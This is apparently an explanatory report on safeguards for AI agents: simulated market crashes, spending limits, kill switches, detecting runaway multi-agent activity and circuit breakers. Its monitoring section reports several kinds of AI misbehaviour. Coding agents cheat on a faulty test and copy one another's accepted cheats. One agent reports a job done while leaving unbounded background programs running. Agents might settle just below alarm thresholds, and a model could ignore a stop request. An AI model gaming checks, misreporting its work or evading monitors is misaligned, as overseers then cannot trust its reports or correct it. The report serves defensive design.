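| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
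| All three agent safeguards | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause didn't start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. It depends on how far the price is from its average over the past five minutes, and the agents sold over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

The source check worked perfectly against the headline, but only because the simulated headline had no second source. If the check failed for half of 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed again. Real hoaxes might also get past a simple check of the source's name. The four replayed in the study had come through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release service, so such a check would probably not have caught them.

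In the table, the hard limits seem to add nothing to the order freeze. They would matter more if the freeze started late or failed. They also protect against a single faulty agent whose trades are too small to move the market price, a case the simulation doesn't include. The freeze reacts to the market as a whole, so it wouldn't stop such an agent from losing all of its owner's money.

### Why a stop-loss made crashes worse

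A stop-loss is an order that sells a position once its price falls to a set level. Many investors regard it as a basic precaution. In the simulation, the stop-loss and the loss limit both acted at a 3% loss, but the stop-loss sold the agent's shares, while the loss limit left the agent holding them. With the stop-loss, the price collapsed by more than half after 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

The reason is loop gain, the number of further forced sales that each forced sale causes. When the simulated market is most fragile, each forced sale of 300 shares lowers the price by about 60 cents. Suppose that drop takes two more agents past their stop-loss level. The loop gain is then 2, and the selling continues until the agents have nothing left to sell. An agent that halts instead adds no sales, so the chain ends there.

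The order freeze didn't help in this case because stop-loss orders go through the broker and bypass the freeze. With both in place, the 2010-sized crash became a collapse in all 150 runs. A deployer who adds safeguards one at a time could easily create this combination by accident.

A freeze can make an investor hold a falling share, which may seem unfair. Wang and Saxena tested this case by letting the asset's true value drop by 8%. Without safeguards, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held on. With the freeze and the limits, the price ended very close to the new value. But in the simulation the price always returns to the true value, and nobody trades with borrowed money. An investor who has borrowed may have to sell when the lender demands repayment. A better rule might halt the agent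 at the limit and then let a person or a slow, simple program decide how to sell.

### False halts and other limits of the simulation

The order freeze also starts when nothing is wrong. In calm conditions, one agent's order moves the price by about 12 cents, so a few orders close together can trigger a freeze. In a calm hour, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered an average of 0.6 false freezes. Gemini agents trade more and triggered 2.4, which at ten minutes each would block their orders for 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five cut these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. With the higher threshold, price falls were still within 1.5 percentage points of those in a market without agents, so it may be the better choice for agents that trade often.

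Wang and Saxena varied the market and the agents in 14 other ways. In each case, the freeze and limits together kept the fall within 1.1 points of what it was without agents. The number of agents needed for a crash varied more. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, the headline caused crashes in only 13% of markets with 400 agents, but in 97% of those with 600. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

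The number of agents can also be misleading. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash every time, which Wang and Saxena point out is about 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of a single stock, while the average Robinhood agent account held roughly $1,700 in October. So the 1,500 simulated agents hold $45 million, or about 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. It's hard to imagine that much of the money being in one stock, at least for now.

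With only one asset, agents can't sell one share to buy another, and trouble can't spread to related funds as it did in August 2015. The value traders know the true price and never run out of money. The agents don't learn, and their decisions come from three models that newer ones are already replacing. TradingAgents, for example, now uses GPT-6 Sol by default. The change of models matters less for the safeguards than for the crash rates, because a position limit works the same way whichever model is trading.

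A more serious omission is that the freeze applies only to the AI agents, while the value traders keep buying. If AI agents became important market makers, freezing them all could leave some shares with almost no buyers, as firms' automatic pauses did in 2010. The DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, similarly warns that during cyberattacks, actions that protect one firm can worsen a disruption when many firms take them at once. An agent that supplies liquidity may therefore need a freeze that gradually reduces its order sizes.

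### Limits for agents that do not trade

Most AI agents don't hold shares, but Wang and Saxena argue that the same principle applies to any agent with real authority. For example, a hospital's ordering system can block an excessive dose, whatever the reasoning behind the order. The deployer has to decide what the agent could do too much of, and keep the count where the agent can't alter it. These are some possible limits for an office agent that buys supplies, writes to customers and manages files.

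| Limit | What to count | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Payments made and promised, across all accounts | A small payment to a fraudster |
| Messages | Recipients, since one email can go to thousands | One message that reveals a secret |
| Deletions | Files removed or overwritten, and their total size | The loss of one vital file |
| Sub-agents | All agents descended from the first, with one shared budget | Work passed to another firm's agent |

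The last column shows why totals aren't enough. A deployer also needs rules about specific actions, such as letting the agent pay only approved suppliers or keeping deleted files for 30 days. Even then, permitted actions can combine to cause harm. If an agent may both update a supplier's bank details and pay invoices, a forged email could lead it to send money to a thief without breaking any limit. The DFSA paper recommends controlling the intended outcome as well as the permitted actions. Here, that could mean blocking payments to any account whose details changed in the past week.

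A sensible limit can fail most quickly when agents can create sub-agents. Suppose an agent may spend $100 and create three sub-agents, each with the same permissions. After three generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents, which can spend $4,000 between them. The simplest remedy is to take every sub-agent's budget out of its parent's, which keeps the total at $100 however many agents there are.

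Agents working in parallel can also break a shared limit by accident. If two of them check a balance of $1,000 at the same moment and each spends $800, each payment appears to be within the limit, but together they total $1,600. The software should set the money aside before it approves a payment, just as RTS 6 requires firms to count orders as soon as they send them.

Repeated actions should have their own limit. An agent that can't complete a booking might try again every few seconds and pay a fee each time. After, say, five similar failures, the software could block the task until a named person restarts it.

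A person could in theory approve every action instead, but Breeden thinks this is probably unrealistic. Wang and Saxena note that somebody who approves a hundred good drafts a day is unlikely to spot a single bad one. Human approval is probably best kept for rare actions that are expensive or impossible to undo.

All of these limits have to run outside the agent's control. ContestTrade, one of the systems that Wang and Saxena examined, runs code written by the model directly on the operator's computer. That code could change a spending limit stored on the same machine. It would be safer for a separate service to hold the company card or password and carry out only the requests that pass its checks, so that the agent cannot pay by itself.

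Access providers can enforce some of these limits, as banks and card companies already do, but each one sees only the spending that goes through it. An agent with a limit of $1,000 at each of five providers can spend $5,000. Knight had the same weakness because it had no firm-wide limit that could block orders. The deployer therefore needs its own overall limit as well as its providers' limits.

### What a kill switch has to reach

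Limits keep the damage small while people work out whether to stop the agent. Without one, the loss depends on how fast the agent causes harm and how long the stop takes:

loss = loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes for the stop to take effect).

If an agent wastes $200 a minute and its deployer needs one minute to notice the problem and ten to decide, the loss is $2,200 even with an instant kill switch. If the agent's access also stays valid for another hour, the loss rises to $14,200. A hard limit of $500 would hold the loss to that amount in both cases.

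That extra hour is a real possibility, because switching off the model may leave much of the agent's work running.

| What has to stop | Why switching off the model may not be enough | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Passwords, access keys and open sessions still work for any program that has them | Cancel them at the provider, and use keys that expire within minutes |
| Pending actions | Scheduled payments and queued messages go out without a new decision | Keep the queue outside the agent, and cancel what is waiting |
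| Copies | The agent may be running on other servers, or restart automatically | Register every copy, and turn off automatic restarts |
| Delegated tasks | Sub-agents and other firms' agents may carry on | Make their permission end when the first agent stops |

Knight's technicians spread a fault from one of its eight servers to the other seven while trying to deal with it. A deployer therefore needs a complete list of an agent's copies before an emergency, along with one command that reaches them all.

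Tasks given to another firm's agent are the hardest to stop. The deployer can withdraw its own permission and money, but usually can't switch off the other firm's agent. RTS 6 deals with a similar problem when a broker's client passes its market access on to others. The broker must be able to tell the streams of orders apart, even if it doesn't know who is behind each one, so it can cut off one without stopping the rest. A payment service could give every delegated task its own number for the same reason.

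The kill switch shouldn't need the agent's cooperation. A model in the middle of a long task could misread or ignore a message asking it to stop. Blocking the agent's requests at the service that carries them out works regardless of what the model does. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, an information company, in which 72% of US banks had no kill switches for AI models or no procedures for reporting their failures.

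### When stopping an agent does harm

Stopping an agent immediately isn't always safe. Suppose an agent buys $10 million of one company's shares and is about to short $10 million of a similar company's to reduce the risk. If somebody stops it between the two trades, its owner is left with an unintended $10 million bet. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. In both cases, stopping halfway might be worse than finishing or never starting.

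A deployer could stop an agent in two stages. It could first block new tasks while letting the agent finish the current one within strict limits, then cut off all access if that fails or takes more than a few minutes. This gradual approach makes sense when an agent is merely confused or slow, but it's dangerous if an attacker may have taken control, because the attacker could keep using the agent during those minutes.

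It's safer still if the model doesn't handle the shutdown. For each kind of task, the deployer can write a short closing procedure in ordinary software, such as completing the second trade, selling the first position slowly or restoring the old database. The agent would have to record its progress as it works so that the software can run the right step. This is much easier for routine tasks than for open-ended ones, because an agent with a wide range of possible actions could stop in too many different situations for anyone to write a procedure for each. That is a good reason to give such an agent less authority.

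Restarting needs as much care as stopping. If false information in an agent's memory caused the problem, switching the agent off and on again will bring the problem back. Wang and Saxena recommend saving a copy of the memory, replaying the day with clean data to find what misled the agent, and restarting it with smaller limits. A named person should decide whether to restart the agent, as RTS 6 requires after a strategy has repeated too often.

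Deployers can practise all of this before they need it. They could start a harmless task with two sub-agents, a one-cent payment scheduled for the next morning and a copy on a second server, then use the kill switch and time how long each part takes to stop. If the payment still goes through, the switch doesn't work yet.

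## Detecting runaway behaviour where there are no prices

A kill switch helps only if somebody notices a problem. When the problem comes from many agents reacting to each other, each deployer may see nothing unusual in its own agent. Such problems are easier to notice in financial markets, because the price combines everyone's actions into one public number.

Market monitors often use the mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best offer. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, point out that it changes only when the balance of supply and demand shifts, so it reflects both traders who accept existing orders and those who post new ones. Years of past prices also show the normal range of its movement in a minute, and Wang and Saxena's order freeze depended on that range.

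When agents exchange messages, code or tasks, no single figure, like a price, sums up their actions. A monitor has to decide what to count, get the records from everyone involved and work out what is normal.

### Activity and repetition

The simplest substitute for a price is the number of messages, tasks or transactions per minute, compared with the same hour in earlier weeks. This works well for detecting a sudden flood. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents soon wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The share of requests accepted, about one in 20,000, may be a better signal than the number of requests, because accepted jobs would also rise in a healthy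 busy period.

A count can easily miss a slow loop. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. They told two agents to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. That is under five tokens a minute, too few to trigger any sensible rate alarm. In another test, an agent that was asked to monitor a file started two background programs with no stopping condition, then reported that the job was done.

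Repetition is another sign of a loop. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an agent as stuck if it makes exactly the same request to a tool three or more times in a row. One model did this in 28.9% of its test runs and another in 12.4%. A second measure flags an agent when more than 75% of the text in one reasoning step matches the step before. But repetition is sometimes correct, as when an agent checks every minute whether a delivery has arrived. Both measures might also have missed the nine-day conversation, because the agents kept finding new things to discuss and eventually designed a protocol for working together.

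Developers can find some loops before an agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults that could cause endless loops, spread over 47 projects. Most involved retries, tool requests or conversations between agents with no limit on their number. The scan finds only the patterns it was built to recognise, so the real number is probably higher. A cap on turns would prevent many of these loops without monitoring.

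### The triggering ratio

A high count of actions doesn't show whether agents are reacting to each other. The triggering ratio, n, is the average number of further actions that each action directly triggers, which is loop gain counted in actions. When activity is steady, n is also the share of actions that were triggered by other actions. This is because each action from outside leads, on average, to 1 / (1 − n) actions including itself, of which n / (1 − n) are triggered.

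If every record names the action that caused it, the ratio is easy to calculate. In a log of 40 tasks, 20 of which name another task as their cause, n is 20/40, or 0.5. Many logs don't record causes. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, show how to estimate the ratio from counts alone:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean count / variance of the counts).

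When independent actions arrive at a steady rate, the variance of the counts equals their mean, so the formula gives 0. Triggered actions arrive in clumps, which raises the variance. Here is an invented log of the same 40 tasks.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks started | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The mean is 4. The squared differences from it add up to 144, and dividing by 9 (one less than the number of minutes) gives a variance of 16. The estimate is 1 − √(4/16), or 0.5. A real estimate would need far more than ten minutes of data.

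The estimated ratio depends heavily on the length of each counting period. If agents wake every four hours to answer messages, a message and its reply never fall in the same minute, so one-minute counts would give a ratio that is much too low. Longer periods capture more of the reactions, but the record then contains fewer periods, which makes the variance harder to estimate. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) finds that the period should grow as the record gets longer.

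Researchers disagree about whether the triggering ratio has risen in financial markets, because the answer depends on the counting period. Filimonov and Sornette estimated that the ratio for the E-Mini rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 after 2007. Hardiman and Bouchaud also found a rise when they used a fixed counting period. But when they halved the period every 18 months to keep up with faster trading, the ratio stayed constant. AI agents are getting faster too, so an apparent rise in their triggering ratio could simply mean that more of their reactions now fit into the counting period.

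The best evidence that the ratio can be useful comes from two days in 2010. On 27 April, prices fell after a rating agency downgraded Greek and Portuguese government debt. The fall and the trading volume were similar to those of the flash crash on 6 May, and until 2:30 p.m. on 6 May trading was speeding up at about the same pace as it had in April. Filimonov and Sornette found that the ratio hardly changed on 27 April, but on 6 May it was already above its 95th percentile by 2:30 p.m. and later peaked at 0.95, compared with an earlier average of 0.72.

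Two days chosen after the fact are a weak test. By definition, an alarm set at the 95th percentile goes off on 5% of readings. With a reading every five minutes, or about 80 in a trading day, it would go off about four times on an ordinary day.

### When an outside cause looks like a cascade

The invented log has another possible explanation. Suppose no agent triggers any other. In three-quarters of the minutes, agents independently start an average of 2 tasks, and in the remaining quarter a software release raises this to 10. The overall mean is still 4. The variance is the 4 expected from independent arrivals plus the variation in the rate itself:

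4 + 0.75 × (2 − 4)² + 0.25 × (10 − 4)² = 16.

The formula again gives 0.5, although the true ratio is zero. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, showed that the error can be larger. They simulated independent events whose rate shifted from time to time, and a standard estimation method gave a ratio close to 1.

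People have made the same mistake with real agents. *Agents of Chaos* reports that, before the experiment with the nine-day conversation, researchers noticed two agents replying to each other repeatedly. Their owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

Something similar happened on a much larger scale on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting alone from those prompted by people, because the agents' software normally wakes them on a regular schedule. Of the accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% posted regularly enough to suggest an agent acting alone, and 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person was probably prompting them. None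 of the six viral episodes that Li traced clearly began with an agent acting alone.

Timing is imperfect evidence, since a technical fault can also make an agent's timing irregular. A 44-hour shutdown provided a check, because every agent had to log in again afterwards. In the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, as one would expect if people were operating them.

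A monitor can look for outside causes by checking whether bursts of activity coincide with software releases, news or scheduled jobs. It could also delay messages between some randomly chosen agents for a few minutes. If only those agents become less active, they were probably reacting to each other.

### Concentration, similarity and delegation

A runaway group of agents may take over a shared resource, such as computing time or storage. One way to measure this is to add up the squares of each user's share, as the formula for independent agents did for model providers. The result depends heavily on knowing who owns each account. Suppose one person runs 88 accounts that each use 0.5% of the available computing time, and each other user uses very little. Counting by account, the sum is 88 × 0.005², or about 0.002. Counting by owner, it is 0.44², or about 0.19. Moltbook had an average of about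 88 agents per person, since security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered agents. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments.

A sudden rise in similarity between agents' outputs could be a sign that they are copying something harmful. A monitor can sample outputs and calculate what share of pairs are nearly identical. But agents that share a model may produce the same output without any contact. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 gave their copy of the code the same name, so 153 of the 435 possible pairs (35%) matched. Agents also become more alike in ordinary ways. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents on Moltbook adopted the norms of the communities they posted in.

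Delegation can run away if agents keep passing on or splitting up tasks. If each task carries its parent's number, a monitor can calculate how long each chain is and how many tasks branch off at each level. It should track both, because an agent that gives work to 500 sub-agents at once creates a very short chain. Comments aren't delegated tasks, but discussions on Moltbook also grew mostly in width. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) estimated that a discussion with ten times as many comments was only about 1.3 times as deep but nearly 13 times as wide.

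Records of a chain can also have gaps where a task moves to another firm or where one agent reads something another left in shared memory. *CASPIAN* (2026) describes a detector that follows influence through messages, memory, tools and running code, because errors can spread through any of them.

### Indicators of what a group can do

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes indicators for a slower kind of runaway behaviour, in which a network of agents develops abilities that no single member has. The table gives one possible way to calculate each indicator and a harmless event that could raise it.

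| Indicator | A possible calculation | A harmless event that could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents creating new tools or agents | Number created per day by existing agents | A popular new template |
| Sudden jumps in ability | Success rate on a fixed set of tasks | A model update |
| Problems that only groups can solve | Group's success rate minus its best member's | The group had more attempts |
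| Tightly connected groups | Share of messages that stay within the same group each week | A long project at one firm |

Most of these would change over days or weeks, so they would be little help with a cascade that lasts minutes.

The paper also warns that agents may learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, and recommends changing triggers that participants can't see. If an alarm goes off when an agent sends 100 messages a minute, a thousand agents might each settle at 99 and still flood the system. However, honest deployers can't tell how to avoid setting off hidden triggers. Learning agents could also find a hidden threshold by trial and error unless it kept changing, because each alarm reveals roughly where it was.

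### How cheating spread among coding agents

All of these signals can look normal while harmful behaviour spreads. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on agents that cheat to pass an automated check. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent might break the instructions by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer it required.

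Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, and software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The table combines results from several experiments with one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
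| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Differences between problems could explain some of the gap between the top two rows, since those teams produced their own cheats. But Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and they copied it far more often when it was labelled "accepted". An instruction could have a similar effect without an example to copy. When lone agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

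Vaid then built networks of 256 agents where each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Most of the early cheating must have had a cause other than contagion, because about 21 of the 191 agents that weren't planted (11%) cheated, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours. The faulty test itself may have been one cause. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did with an empty record. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater.

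Counting submissions would not have revealed the cheating, since each agent submitted once per round whether it cheated or not. There was no delegation to measure. Comparing the code might not have helped either, because in the experiment where Vaid checked, every cheating agent wrote its own version. The success rate on the visible tests would have risen as cheating spread, so the group would have seemed to be improving.

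The results may not apply to every model or task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. The habit also weakened when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Of these new agents, 39% cheated on the next problem if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it hadn't.

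### Setting a threshold without a known normal state

One objection is that nobody can set an alarm without knowing what normal activity looks like. Moltbook supports this. According to De Marzo and colleagues, the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 around the launch, then fell by more than 90%. A threshold based on the first month would soon have been useless. Discussions also had no typical size. About 0.5% of posts received roughly 62% of all comments, so a very large discussion was unusual but not a sign of trouble.

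Other patterns were steadier. The distribution of how long posts stayed active was almost the same for February and August posts. On average, a ten-hour-old post received comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. A monitor could therefore look for discussions that don't slow down as they age, even while total activity is changing.

Testing the agents beforehand could also supply a threshold. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts have shared it. The researchers measured how one agent responded as that number changed, and from this they could predict whether a post would spread through a simulated network and how many initial sharers it needed. Such a prediction would go out of date if the agents learned or different agents joined.

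Warnings from live data may come too late if the population of agents grows quickly. A system close to a tipping point usually takes longer to settle after a small disturbance, and a monitor can measure that delay. The theoretical model in *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) suggests that this warning sign works when deployment is slow but not when it is fast, because conditions change before the slower recovery becomes visible.

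The best reply to the objection is that some checks don't need a normal range. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A hidden test compares the code with what it is supposed to do, so it can reveal a fault on the first day. Checking every submission may be expensive, but a small random sample is often enough. If 30% of submissions are cheats, as in the networks after three more rounds, a sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one. If only 2% are cheats, a sample of about 150 has a 95% chance.

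Hidden tests can contain mistakes, as the visible ones did, and agents that receive enough results may work out what the tests contain. Finding a cheat doesn't stop other agents from copying it. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Removing rejected work from the shared record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

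Checking individual pieces of work also fails when each action is acceptable and only the total is harmful. Each of the 2.4 million job requests in Anthropic's experiment could have been valid. In such cases, the system's capacity can serve as the threshold. If a system can process 100 jobs an hour and agents are adding 150, the queue grows by 50 an hour, which clearly can't continue, even without past data for comparison.

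A negotiation or a news summary may have no correct answer to test against and no obvious capacity limit. The operator would probably need people to read a random sample, and would likely discover harm more slowly than a stock exchange would.

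## Designing a halt for many agents at once

A kill switch stops one deployer's agents, which does little when hundreds of deployers' agents are reacting to each other. A circuit breaker slows or halts activity across many participants when a measurement crosses a threshold. Its designer has to choose what triggers the halt, whom it covers, how long it lasts and how activity restarts. Stock exchanges have revised these choices several times, usually after a day of market turmoil.

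### What triggers the halt

US share markets have one rule for halting the whole market and another for halting a single security. The market-wide rule appears in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide on the SEC's website for investors. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

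The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which the exchanges run jointly, also sets a price band for each security. For large companies, the band normally extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the best bid or offer stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading pauses on every exchange for at least five minutes (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*). The plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to change the widths of the bands.

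The two rules measure from different starting points. The market-wide halt measures from yesterday's close, which doesn't move, so a slow fall eventually triggers it. The price band follows the market down, which is why the exchange pause never started in Wang and Saxena's fake-headline simulation. Anyone designing a monitor that counts agents' tasks has to make the same choice. A monitor that compares today's count with last month's would catch a slow build-up, but it would also go off if the service became popular.

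Without past data, any threshold is partly a guess. The exchanges have this problem with overnight trading, for which the SEC approved price bands in 2026. According to the LULD Plan's submission, they will start with provisional bands, collect data, and then propose lasting ones. An agent marketplace could sensibly do the same.

### The magnet effect

People may change their behaviour if they expect a halt. An investor who fears being unable to sell for 15 minutes has a reason to sell now, and each such sale brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it raises loop gain when the market is already unstable.

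*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with a circuit breaker. In the model, as the price approaches the threshold, it becomes much more volatile, trading volume surges, and large falls become more likely. The paper also reports market data that support the model. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) found that the breaker's presence makes the price more likely to reach the threshold.

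Whether a circuit breaker helps or harms overall depends on why people trade, according to a summary of the research in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023). A halt does harm if it blocks trades that let people share risk, and it can help if it blocks irrational speculation.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in its main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to end the day's trading. The market closed early on 4 and 7 January, and the authorities suspended the rule from the 8th. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed the market in finding the right price and contributed to volatility.

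Other evidence is less clear. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares approaching their own upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the index was 3% from the market-wide threshold, but this involved only a small group of shares. A falling market also doesn't always reach the threshold. On 4 April 2025, the S&P 500 was down 5.56% by 3 p.m., according to Money's *Could Automatic Trading Halts Stop a Stock Market Crash?*, but it never reached the 7% threshold.

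The effect is hard to measure because a market that has fallen 6% on bad news might well have fallen 7% without a breaker. A fair test would compare it with a market that was exposed to the same news but had no threshold, and such pairs hardly exist.

For AI agents, the strength of the effect probably depends on what they lose by being halted. An agent that needs computing time within the hour would book early if it saw a halt approaching, while one that can wait until tomorrow has no reason to rush. The marketplace could reduce the rush by promising that a halt will never interrupt existing rentals or block their renewal. It could also trigger halts based on volatility instead of a particular price, which had weaker side effects in the theoretical study *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*.

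### How often a halt would start by mistake

Suppose a monitor tests a market once a minute, and each test has a 0.01% chance of going off when nothing is wrong. A day has 1,440 minutes, so false alarms average

1,440 × 0.0001 = 0.144 a day,

or about one a week. If the monitor runs the same test on a thousand markets, it produces 144 false alarms a day. If one real cascade happens each month, the operators will see more than 4,000 false alarms for every real one.

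The disruption from false alarms depends on how much each alarm stops. If an alarm pauses only its own market for five minutes, each market loses about five minutes a week, which would be tolerable for most. If any alarm pauses all thousand markets, a false alarm interrupts them after about every ten minutes of activity, and they are all halted for roughly a third of the time.

A stricter test is hard to calibrate. To limit false alarms to one a week across all thousand markets, each market's test could raise one only about once in ten million minutes. One market would take 19 years to produce that much data. A thousand markets would produce it in a week, but combining their records helps only if the markets behave alike.

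Requiring two signals at once can prevent many false halts. If two tests each have a 0.01% false-alarm rate and are independent, both will go off by chance about once every ten weeks across the thousand markets. But a software release could easily increase both the number of messages and the amount of repetition. If the second test goes off in even 10% of the first one's false alarms, the thousand markets will still have 14 false halts a day.

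### Whom the halt covers

Small, local halts therefore seem safer, but they can cause trouble when the things they stop depend on each other. This happened on the morning of 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in Asian markets. There were 1,278 halts in individual securities that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, according to *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a report from the New York Stock Exchange.

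Of those halts, 1,061 were in exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold shares or other assets and trade like a single share. Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the holdings are worth $100 and the fund trades at $98, a market maker can buy the fund, sell the shares in the fund and keep the $2 difference. To do this, it must know what the shares are worth and be able to trade them.

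That morning, many market makers could do neither. Ten minutes after the market opened, only 54% of the securities listed on the New York Stock Exchange had started trading, and volatility halts had stopped others. The funds could then fall much further than their holdings. InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* describes a fund that traded below $50 while its holdings were never worth less than $71. Exchanges halted that fund ten times. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, later said that orderly trading in a fund requires a smoothly functioning market in its holdings, according to Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016).

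Missing share prices can't explain everything. The SEC compared three funds that all follow the S&P 500 and held much the same shares. Two stayed fairly close to the price of S&P 500 futures. The third was halted twice, and between the halts the gap between its bid and offer prices grew to more than 250 times the average, so something about the trading in that fund must also have mattered. Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to be halted as those with the smallest. Heavy selling and a lack of buyers moved prices enough to trigger halts, so the halts were partly a result of the trouble as well as a cause.

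The trading halts slowed the recovery. In 2015 the price bands that triggered them allowed the most actively traded securities to move 10% in either direction for the first 15 minutes, then narrowed to 5% at 9:45. A fund could fall from $100 to $90 before 9:45 without leaving its band, but a quick rebound after that would reach the upper edge at $94.50. More than 60% of the day's halts came while prices were rising, and most of those came after the bands narrowed.

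Other safeguards also reduced the number of buyers. Market makers told the exchange's researchers that they held back partly because the S&P 500 was close to the 7% threshold and a market-wide halt might leave them stuck with what they had bought. Some reached risk limits that the Market Access Rule requires, and couldn't place more orders until staff overrode the limits. Their explanation is plausible, though these firms had a reason to blame the rules for their own withdrawal. Each safeguard made sense by itself, but nobody had tested them together on a day like that.

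For AI agents, this suggests mapping dependencies before deciding what to halt. Suppose agents sell reports that rely on data from one market and computing time from another. If a halt stops only the data market, the sellers can't deliver the reports they have promised and may start bidding wildly for substitutes. The operator could pause new orders for reports at the same time and extend the deadlines for existing ones.

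Wilson and colleagues also suggest studying a market-wide breaker that depends on how many securities have halted. Such a breaker could work well for agents. With a thousand markets, five-minute pauses and the false-alarm rate above, 0.5 markets would be paused by mistake on average at any moment. If false alarms were independent, the chance of ten mistaken pauses at once would be less than one in a billion. Ten simultaneous pauses would therefore indicate a shared cause, though that cause could be harmless, such as a popular software release.

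A halt could also apply only to agents using a particular model. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails that could restrict or halt all trading when faulty AI models cause a crash. She raised this as a question for simulations to explore, not as a policy proposal. A halt on one model would be hard to apply because an exchange usually can't tell which model is behind an order. It could be much narrower than a full halt if only a few agents used the faulty model, but if most did, it could remove many of the buyers too.

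### How long it lasts

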